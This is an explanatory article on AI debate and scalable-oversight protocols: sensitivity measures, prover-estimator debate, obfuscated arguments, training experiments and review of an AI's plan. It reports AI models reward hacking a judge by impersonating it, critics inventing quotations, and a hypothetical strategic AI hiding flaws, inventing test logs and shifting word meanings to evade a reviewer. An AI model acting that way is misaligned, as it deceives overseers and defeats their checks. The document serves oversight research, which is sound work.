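The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. At a given split, a set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse the conclusion. If she says that all ten steps of the hospital plan are true, each step is a sensitive block on its own. If she says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because the remaining 49 are not a majority.

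Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights in every sensitive block have to add up to at least 1, and he makes the total as small as he can:

fbs = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the subclaims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity (fbs), and Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ / fbs. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her wrong answers would reverse it, so they form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/fbs, without knowing which answers are wrong.

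Bob doesn't have to pick every statement with equal odds. Suppose a step of the plan holds only if the pharmacy backup restores and at least five of nine test clinics can open their records. Alice says that all ten statements are true. Bob gives the backup a weight of 1 and each clinic a weight of 1/5, for a total of 2.8, so he picks the backup 36% of the time and each clinic 7% of the time. With equal weights, he would pick the backup only 10% of the time, although the whole step depends on it, and the step's sensitivity would count as 10 rather than 2.8. The random spot-checks that Chen and colleagues use with a single AI rely on a condition that Li and colleagues describe as the equal-weight case of their own.

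The idea is older than debate, and *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, traces a closely related measure to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He asked how many randomly chosen places a checker has to compare to notice that a string differs from the expected one in a way that changes the result.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) also defines the measure as the largest total weight that can be spread over the sensitive blocks when the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. This maximum equals Bob's minimum. In a debate, a dishonest Alice can use these weights to decide how to spread her lies, much as Bob spread his errors in prover-estimator debate. Fractional block sensitivity is the same number as the ρ that measured stability there.

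### What the guarantee costs

The main result shows that Alice wins every debate by being honest if she can split every claim within the limit and answer every subclaim correctly. It also shows that if her answer to the top claim is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels, whatever strategy she uses. Since an honest Alice never loses, a single loss is enough to reject her claim. Li and colleagues repeat the debate on the order of ρᵈ log n times, where n is the length of the question, so the chance of missing a false claim is very small.

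Alice's work in one debate is proportional to d(T_D + qT), where T_D is the time she needs to split a claim, q is the number of subclaims and T is the time she needs to answer one. For the hospital plan, she makes three splits and gives 30 answers. Bob solves one optimisation problem per round, and the theorems give no running time for this. With an arbitrary rule and ten subclaims, he might have to consider up to 1,023 blocks, but with a majority rule he can get the weights immediately from the problem's symmetry. The judge rules on one leaf per debate.

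The table applies this to trees with three levels:

| Argument | Limit ρ | An honest Alice with a true claim | Debates needed to catch a false claim 95% of the time | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital plan, all 10 must hold | 4 | Loses at once | – | 1,000 |
| Hospital plan, all 10 must hold | 10 | Always wins | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 66 of 99 in favour | 4 | Always wins | About 190 | 970,299 |
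| 50 of 99 in favour | 4 | Loses at once | – | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | Always wins | About 374,000 | 970,299 |

The protocol saves a lot of work when the majority is comfortable. The limit also forces a dishonest Alice to lie about many studies. She would prefer to claim a bare majority of 50 and misreport a single study, but that breaks the limit. She has to claim at least 66, so if the real number is below 50, at least 17 of those claims are false.

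The protocol does not help with the hospital plan. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at the first split even though her plan is sound. With a limit of 10, she wins, but the judge would do better to read the whole plan. Unless a delicate true argument is short, it can therefore win only if the limit is set so high that the debate is pointless.

Under a limit, honesty is Alice's best strategy only if she has a sturdy argument to offer. Otherwise, she can do better by exaggerating. Suppose 52 of 99 studies support a claim, so it is true but delicate. If Alice reports 52, she loses. If she reports 66, only 14 of those answers are false, and she survives a single debate on a one-level tree 79% of the time.

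A plan doesn't have to be sturdy at every level, though. Suppose all ten steps must hold, but each rests on two levels of evidence with majorities of 66 to 33. The published rules use a single limit for every level, but the proof works level by level, so the limit could be 10 at the top and 4 at each of the two levels below. A false claim would then lose at least one debate in 160, and about 480 debates would catch it 95% of the time, even though the tree has 98,010 leaves.

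"Dominant" also needs qualifying. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an Alice who gives the wrong answer may still win 63 single debates out of 64, while an honest one wins all 64, so each debate gives her only a slight incentive to be honest. Bob's procedure of drawing lots is nearly unbeatable only over a long series of debates. In a single debate, he would do better to go straight to the false leaf if he happens to know where it is.

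The long series of debates makes the protocol vulnerable to judges' mistakes. The theorem assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer and is right by definition. If judges wrongly rejected true leaves 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Asking several people about any leaf that is judged against her would reduce this risk, unless they all make the same mistake.

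### What each debater has to know

In sensitive debate, Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to work out which of them was false. Alice must know enough to answer every subclaim she writes.

This is a serious restriction if Alice honestly believes that the hospital plan will fail. She has to mark at least one step as false to defend that answer, and Bob will always pick a step she has marked. One debate leads the judge to the flaw if she knows where it is, but if she knows only that there is a flaw, she has to guess at every level and wins 1 debate in 1,000. She is then in the same position as Bob in a recursive debate about an obfuscated argument.

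Bob's role requires so little knowledge that the judge could play it, using a computer to solve the optimisation problem and draw the lots. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves more generally that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, the debate reduces to a protocol with a single AI and the same guarantees.

Some majority arguments don't need Alice either. If people can judge each study directly, they can sample some and estimate the share in favour. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) acknowledges this about its own experiments, where the conclusion was a majority over random partial views of an image. Alice becomes useful when the studies rest on further claims that someone has to spell out.

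### Why the cost can't fall much further

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. Their lower bound on the work of checking applies to each argument tree separately, and their protocol matches it up to a constant factor. An ordinary lower bound would show only that some arguments take a lot of work to check.

To see why, let Bob and the judge work together. They can see the whole hospital plan and ask Alice anything, but they can find out whether a leaf is true only by getting a human ruling on it. Suppose they get 500 rulings. However they choose which leaves to check, there is some leaf they check at most half the time. If that leaf is false and the rest are true, at least half the time they see exactly what they would have seen with a sound plan.

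In general, after m rulings, the probability of accepting a true argument differs from that of accepting some false one by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, Bob and the judge need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ rulings, which is 900 for the hospital plan and 53 for the tree in which every majority is 66 to 33.

The bound assumes that every leaf is a separate question. If several leaves depended on the same fact, one ruling could settle them all. The bound also applies to a given tree, so Alice may be able to reduce it by finding a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. The July revision had left open whether stability is necessary. For arguments that stay delicate, the bound largely settles that it is, as long as people's judgement is a black box that debaters can only query.

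The 900 rulings include any that Bob gets for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs to make only one ruling because Bob has already checked all 1,000 leaves. If Bob can predict rulings, he could save the judge's time here too by holding the 190 debates with Alice alone and bringing the judge only a leaf he expects the judge to reject.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* deals only with the judge's share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to be sure of the right answer. For the hospital plan, 11 bits are enough. Bob writes the number of the false leaf in ten bits. The judge reads those, then reads one more bit to check whether that leaf is true.

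Nine bits are not enough for the judge. If she reads nine bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, there are at most 511 places where she might ever look, so she would never look at some of the 1,000 leaves, although each of them could change the answer. By the same reasoning, she must read about 20 bits for a question that depends on a million. Letting her choose at random saves at most about three bits, even if she may be wrong a third of the time.

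Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse of their main result. If a logarithmic number of bits is enough to settle a question, an ordinary debate of manageable length can also settle it, provided the judge has a fixed reference sheet for questions of the same length. Researchers are unlikely to find an efficiently solvable question that needs many more bits soon, because proving that one needs even six more than the logarithm would require a breakthrough in a different field, the study of how large circuits have to be.

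This result does not depend on sensitivity. The question of whether an odd number of a million statements are true has a fractional block sensitivity of a million, the highest possible, but the judge needs to read only about 23 bits because an all-powerful Bob can always point to the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge would have to read if the debaters were limited, or if she also had to ask people for their judgement. For the hospital plan, the gap between 11 bits and 900 rulings arises because Bob doesn't know where to point.

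Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol ignores. The other possibility is to open the black box, but that would mean reading the code that implements human judgement, which they consider implausible.

The July revision makes a more practical suggestion, that debaters write their mathematical subclaims as proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and debate only the rest. This relies on the possibility that most delicate arguments are mathematical and most others rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. It wouldn't help the hospital, whose plan is delicate but not mathematical. As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published replies to the sensitive-debate paper and no trials of its protocol with language models.

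## Debates between trained language models

The theorems about prover-estimator debate show that both sides have good strategies, but not that training would produce them. In 2026 Guan and Hou, of Harvard University, tested whether it would by training small language models. They describe their experiment as the first to train both debaters in this protocol from start to finish. The models never learned to play the game well, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

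### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer is correct, which the prover and the estimator debate down to a leaf. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replace the human judge and check the leaf several times, and the majority verdict counts.

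Both debaters began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. In each of up to 100 training rounds, Guan and Hou ran three debates per claim, then adjusted the estimator to make its probabilities more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

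The researchers trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. They updated the prover only every fifth round, because in the theory the estimator adapts to the prover.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Guan and Hou conclude that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Models with three and eight billion parameters gave similar results, with rewards close to zero. The largest needed 200 gigabytes of graphics memory and four days for 120 rounds.

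In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the claim above it, and the leaf had no direct connection to that subclaim. The judge can rule correctly on such a leaf and learn nothing about the original claim. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not a result of model size or the details of the set-up. In their account, incoherent subclaims make the judge's verdicts noisy. The estimator learns poorly from these verdicts, so it makes no consistent errors for the prover to exploit. The models therefore never face the incentives that the theory describes.

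This account of what went wrong is plausible, but the paper's list of limitations suggests simpler explanations. The models were small, the hardware ruled out large training batches, and nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent subclaims. On the stated schedule, the prover also received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, so it is not surprising that it barely changed. This small change also makes it hard to accept the abstract's claim that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

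Guan and Hou describe two systems for comparison, a single model that answers directly and a conventional recursive debate, but report results for neither. If the models had learned under recursive debate but not under prover-estimator debate, that would be evidence against the new rules. Without those results, it remains possible that the models were too weak for any kind of debate. The set-up also seems to omit two rules of the protocol, since Guan and Hou don't mention the prover saying whether an estimate is too high or too low, or gaining points when the estimator's probabilities contradict each other.

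Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation, and did not plant flaws or measure obfuscation. QuALITY would be a weak test of obfuscation even for models that learned well. Guan and Hou assume that anyone with basic reading skills can easily answer its questions, so a debater who doubts a subclaim can look it up in the passage.

They recommend getting the training to work before testing deep trees with hidden flaws. Researchers would start with leaves that a program can check exactly, collect coherent splits, and train the estimator alone before letting the two models compete.

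### A critic that keeps the judge honest

Larger models can learn from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from its judge without doing the task well. Alice, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solves a competition-style mathematics problem. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Each debater's score is its share of the votes, so if six go to Alice, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

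Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, in part by inserting comments that impersonated it. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy rose and then fell.

With Bob, she didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

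The judge could read each solution in full, so nobody had to choose what to expand. But Kenton and colleagues tested whether Bob could recognise wrong answers. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

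Wrong answers were therefore not especially hard for Bob to recognise, but it is less clear whether he could locate the mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge was hard to persuade or the critic had nothing specific to point to, as with an obfuscated argument. Even if the critic finds a bad step, the judge may still have to solve the problem alone, since flawed reasoning can reach the right answer.

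In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her early attempts were crude, with unexplained leaps and final answers that her working didn't support. In one solution she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because that was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Alice had no reason to prefer a well-hidden mistake to a correct solution, whereas a strategic author with a bad plan may have no correct solution to offer.

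Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to this kind of exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players. A critic's success rate is therefore poor evidence that it finds real flaws. The word limit helps, but it leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

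### Critics that miss ordinary mistakes

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps when none of the models has been trained for debate. A proposer writes a program or solves a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. They used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and five pairs of models. Their score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

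Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the pairs and had no effect for the other two. Where it helped, the share of incorrect answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. When its verdict was correct, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

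The critics missed some flaws, and their most common error was to endorse a wrong answer. These misses differ from obfuscated arguments, because Bob knows that an obfuscated argument is wrong, while a critic that endorses an answer has judged it correct. The flaws were also mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, since the proposers argued for answers they had produced themselves and weren't being trained to persuade.

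According to Elasky and colleagues, the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, partly because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That reason is doubtful because the problem first appeared in debates with many rounds. A better reason is that the judge sees the whole answer. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, without finding the faulty line. In the three successful pairs, further rounds of argument changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

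### Models that persuade each other

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked the models to cooperate. Two strong models that had given different answers to an expert-level question exchanged arguments for up to five turns. They looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final verdict. The experiment used 620 questions, and exactly one of the two strong models had answered each question correctly.

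On average, the judges chose the correct answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate, in which neither model could change its answer, and 57.0% when the two models argued separately. The judges contributed very little to the 62.1% figure, because the strong models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Trusting whichever model was more accurate on each set of questions would have given 64.6%.

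Jiang and colleagues describe an "agreement trap," in which both models settle on the wrong answer because one that started with the right answer accepted an argument for the wrong one without finding the flaw. These flaws were hard enough to find that a capable model accepted the argument. GPT-4o moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 36% of its decisions.

They still weren't obfuscated arguments, because the model that gave in no longer thought the conclusion was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and acknowledge that a dishonest one could defeat both their protocol and debate. Looking for a crux wouldn't help Bob with the flawed hospital plan, because he can't name a step on which he and Alice disagree, even though they disagree about whether the plan will work.

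### What an experiment would have to detect

In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving and Barnes agreed that experiments since 2020 were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Irving, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, thought this had discouraged detailed work on the problem.

The 2026 studies don't meet Barnes's standard that judges should be right very reliably. Judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were right 62% of the time, and the target in the physics debates was more than 90%. When judges make so many ordinary mistakes, a few losses to hidden flaws are hard to notice. For example, if judges are normally right in 80% of debates and obfuscated arguments lower this to 75%, the usual sample-size formula gives about 1,100 debates of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

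More debates won't help us study obfuscated arguments if none of them contains one. Irving therefore said his institute hoped to build datasets that probe the problem. Several recent datasets deal with related questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) is a tool for comparing protocols. According to the paper, debate gives a model a reason to be truthful if the model knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly. A test of obfuscation would need questions on which the opponent can't catch and convincingly refute a lie.

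*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as at least as relevant to philosophy as to other fields. One of its tests measures how well models rank critiques, using 856 pairs of critiques of 255 arguments. A good score shows that a model recognises a strong critique once someone has written it, but with an obfuscated argument, nobody can write the critique that names the flaw.

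*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses 100 items about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each item gives one debater a correct statement and the other an incorrect one. The items record which statement is correct, but not how hard it is to find the flaw in an argument for the incorrect one.

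A direct test would need to mix sound arguments with flawed ones of the same structure, where the researchers know which leaf is false but neither debater does. Researchers could build these arguments from factoring problems whose answers they chose in advance, but judges might then learn only to distrust arguments about factoring.

### The step that a safety case depends on

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what would follow if obfuscated arguments could win. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. It might work for twelve hours and then send out a paper, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The case rests on four claims:

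1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The few remaining errors are not enough to cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments would break the second claim. Since people can't check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that expands every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every path. They must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that these answers are mostly true. For the flawed hospital plan, the full process would find the backup that doesn't restore, but a recursive debate with a guessing opponent would almost always miss it.

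As an extra check, the company would use a paper only if it survived several debates in a row. This wouldn't help much against a well-hidden flaw, because an opponent guessing where the flaw is would probably miss it every time.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require a proof that debate approximates the full process, whatever protocol the developers choose, and a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play close to optimally. They wrote shortly before prover-estimator debate was published and hoped it would avoid obfuscated arguments. But that protocol is useful only if arguments are stable, and they had no evidence that small changes in probabilities would leave the full process's answers unchanged.

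The safety case also calls for trial debates. In mathematics and other fields where the truth is known, researchers would compare human verdicts with the correct answers. In other fields, they would look for known human biases. These trials would show how well people judge the statements put to them, but people could judge every statement correctly and still miss a flaw in a branch of the argument that nobody expanded.

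Buhl and colleagues list whether obfuscated arguments emerge and whether training reliably reaches good play as separate open empirical questions. Guan and Hou's results bear on the training question. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics exploited the judge, which bears on how far developers can trust the judging. Neither experiment tested whether debate would match the full process when an author hides a flaw.

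Buhl and colleagues also note that the full process itself might miss an author using the same term in different senses in different branches. In one part of the hospital plan, "backup" might mean a copy made last night, and in another, any copy at all. Every leaf could be true in its own sense and the plan could still fail, and a judge who sees one leaf at a time couldn't notice. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but it isn't part of prover-estimator debate. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine the two.

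## A human reviewer questioning an AI's plan

Nearly all of the protocols and experiments so far gave the judge a second AI or expert with a reason to point out flaws. Someone reviewing the hospital plan will often have only the AI that wrote it. She can open any step, task or leaf and ask about it, but she has to decide where to look.

Barnes told Filan that she didn't want people to choose which branch of a debate to expand. They would "just be guessing every time", because only the debaters know whether a branch will end at a mistake.

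### What fifty random checks can find

Suppose the reviewer has time to check 50 of the plan's 1,000 leaves and picks them at random. If one leaf is false, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If 20 are false, she has about a 64.5% chance of finding at least one.

| False leaves in the plan | Chance that 50 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
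| 5 | 22.7% | 450 |
| 20 | 64.5% | 138 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

These figures assume she recognises a false leaf when she sees one. They don't depend on where the false leaves are, as long as she draws each leaf separately. But people often read a plan by opening one task and checking everything under it. If she spends her 50 checks on five whole tasks, and the 20 false leaves belong to 20 different tasks, her chance of finding at least one is about 68%. If the author has put all 20 in two tasks, it falls to about 10%.

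A better way of questioning the AI wouldn't help much when the plan has a single flaw. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of checking a single AI works for every computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement. This is because some results depend on every answer being right. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the number of human answers grows with 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers that can be wrong without changing the conclusion. For a plan that still works with 2% of its leaves false, 1/ε is 50. For the hospital plan, ε is below 1 in 1,000, so 1/ε is larger than the number of leaves.

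### What the author's answers give away

The reviewer can do better than choosing at random what to expand if the author's answers help her decide, and how much they help depends on the author. The comparison below is based on reasoning about the argument tree, and experiments support only parts of it.

A fallible author answers truthfully, so the reviewer can ask it which leaves it assumed without checking, which it would test first, and which it took from documentation that may be out of date. Suppose it names 50 leaves, and there is a 60% chance that the false one is among them. Checking those 50 gives her a 60% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 5% if she checks 50 at random. The 60% is invented, but asking is worthwhile if the true figure is anything above 5%.

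It is uncertain how well real systems can report their doubts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews evidence that language models' explanations leave out factors that influenced their answers, and that the models don't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. Barnes describes another difficulty. An AI may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, but have no record of the cases it worked on, so it can't explain how it knows something even if it tries.

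A strategic AI that knows the pharmacy backup can't be restored will leave it off its list of suggested checks. If the reviewer checks only the items on that list, her chance of finding the flaw drops from 5% to zero.

But here the AI is hiding a flaw, so questions near it are risky. If the reviewer opens the pharmacy task and asks when someone last tested the backup, the AI has to refuse, give a vague answer or invent a test. If it invents one, she can ask for the log, the date and the technician's name, and compare them with the hospital's own records. Each invented detail also has to fit everything else the AI has said. This only works if she opens the right part of the plan, because the AI can truthfully answer every question about other parts, such as the step on staff training.

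An AI that gives an obfuscated argument has no false detail to hide, so it can discuss any leaf as candidly as a fallible AI would. If the reviewer asks which leaves it doubts, it can truthfully say that all 1,000 look equally doubtful.

This author only has to lie about the plan as a whole. If it is certain that exactly one leaf is false, its honest estimate is 99.9% for each leaf and zero for the plan. To claim that the plan has a 99% chance of working, it could raise its estimate for each leaf to 99.999% and say that the leaves are independent. The reviewer can't tell 99.9% from 99.999% by opening 50 leaves, so her chance of catching this author depends only on how many leaves are false. The closest evidence comes from the physics debates, where people who knew that a conclusion was wrong couldn't say which step was wrong.

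### Questioning a saved copy

If the AI writes out each branch only when the reviewer opens it, it can also adapt the details to her choice. Suppose one step says that every department has a backup, and another says that restoring the backups would lose at most a day's work. The AI can explain "backup" as any earlier copy if she opens the first step, and as last night's copy if she opens the second. If she opens only one, she has no chance of finding out that the two steps use the word in different senses.

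When Barnes described this trick, Filan recognised it as the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. A debater did this in the physics debates by using "iceberg" sometimes to mean the ice alone and sometimes to mean the ice plus the air bubble inside it. The difference mattered to an argument about how much water the iceberg displaced.

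Cross-examination prevents this by fixing what a statement means when the AI makes it. The protocol saves a copy of the AI at that point, and the questioner can later ask the copy whether "backup" means the one made last night. The copy has no information about which step she has opened, so it can't tailor its answer to that step. If it answers at random, she can ask several copies. With even odds, five copies all agree only 1 time in 16, so she will usually see a contradiction. If the copies always give the same answer, the meaning is settled and one of the two steps is false.

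Barnes first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need, but the list would have been far too long. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that didn't know what had happened after the disputed statement. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so for their experiments Barnes and Christiano proposed questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement.

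A person reviewing a language model's plan can do much the same by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and asking her question there. She has to word it so that it doesn't reveal which step she has opened, and she has to notice for herself when a word has two meanings. In a debate between copies of one model, by contrast, Barnes expects the opponent to know which meaning the saved copy will give and to choose the branch that fails under that meaning.

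Cross-examination stops an AI from moving the flaw in its plan, but it doesn't show the reviewer where the flaw is. If the AI would otherwise adapt the details to whichever part she expands, cross-examination raises her chance of finding the flaw from zero to that of a random search, or higher if she catches a contradiction. In an obfuscated argument, the flaw is in a fixed place from the start, so she has no contradiction to find.

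### Experiments with one expert and one judge

In consultancy, a judge questions a single expert. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline for debate, but it is also the closest experimental counterpart to one person reviewing one AI's plan. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in an experiment with people in every role. The judges were given hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer.

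The consultant had read the story and defended one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions for as many rounds as she liked, but each round slightly lowered her score. In each round, the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of verified quotations, or about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask about anything, but the consultant chose which passages she saw. In the debates, two experts defended opposite answers and shared the same allowance.

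Judges chose the correct answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. The debates were about a third shorter and used 61% as much quoted text. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, or about one in seven of all consultancies.

The consultants could read the whole story, so the dishonest ones resemble a strategic author who knows where the flaw is. Questioning them often failed to expose it. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as experts become more skilled. By contrast, 46% of the errors in debate came from an honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, which more skill should reduce. The experiment doesn't cover authors who can't locate the flaw, because the answer was always in the text.

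The comparison was not perfectly controlled. All 19 participants worked for New York University, and 12 of them were on its student debate team. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June. Judges may have had more practice by then, which, if anything, would have favored consultancy.

When the language model GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that the model was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing, or that their prompts didn't bring out its abilities. This result is only weak evidence about the much stronger models that exist now.

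Later experiments mostly agree with the human result. Zhang and colleagues report that two 2024 studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, found that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage was less consistent in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where consultants defended their own answers.

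Zhang and colleagues also report trials that come closer to drill-down, with language models in both roles. A prover model answers a question and lists checkable subclaims. A verifier model can then accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. In two tests with 198 difficult science questions, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers and told it to defend wrong ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, but the difference could be due to chance.

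When Sonnet answered the same questions honestly, it got 47 of them wrong at first, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (14.9%) without a change. An author who believes a wrong answer may be harder to catch than one who is lying. But Sonnet had found these questions hard enough to get wrong, so they were probably harder for Haiku too.

On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25.0% of its correct ones. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, Gemini accepted 36.9% of the wrong first answers unchanged and 73.5% of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. A human reviewer may likewise leave the parts of a plan outside her field unchallenged.

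### When passed checks justify accepting a plan

Zhang and colleagues' main result gives conditions under which passed checks justify accepting a claim, even if the reviewer doesn't know how the AI reached it. Their example is a ten-session conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, which gives 10 requirements. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions must not clash over a room or over a speaker, which gives another 90.

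The organiser writes this list herself before questioning the AI. In each round she draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing it, whatever the AI says.

She keeps score with an evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where q̄ is the highest probability with which a false claim could pass the check. A failed check ends the review. She accepts the schedule once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is prepared to take. If she carries out each check correctly with probability c and draws from J requirements, then

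q̄ = 1 − c/J.

With J = 100, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, she needs 332 passed checks. Checking all 100 requirements once without mistakes would take less work and settle the question.

A reviewer who makes no mistakes needs 2,995 checks for the hospital plan, or 149 if she knows that any failing plan has at least 20 false leaves. The table's figures are lower because they were calculated for a reviewer who never draws the same leaf twice.

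The reviewer's mistakes can also make her reject a sound plan. If she makes a mistake in 1% of her checks, she needs about 150 checks instead of the 149 she would need if she made no mistakes, and she has about a 22% chance of getting through all of them without a mistake. The protocol can't guarantee a sound plan a better chance of being accepted than this.

The guarantee against accepting a false claim requires the following:

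- The claim and the records stay fixed. If the AI revises its plan, the review starts again.
- Each check that counts as evidence has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers.
- The reviewer's error rate has a known upper limit, even if the AI words its answers to confuse her.

Enough checks must also fit into her time, or she will have to reject a true claim.

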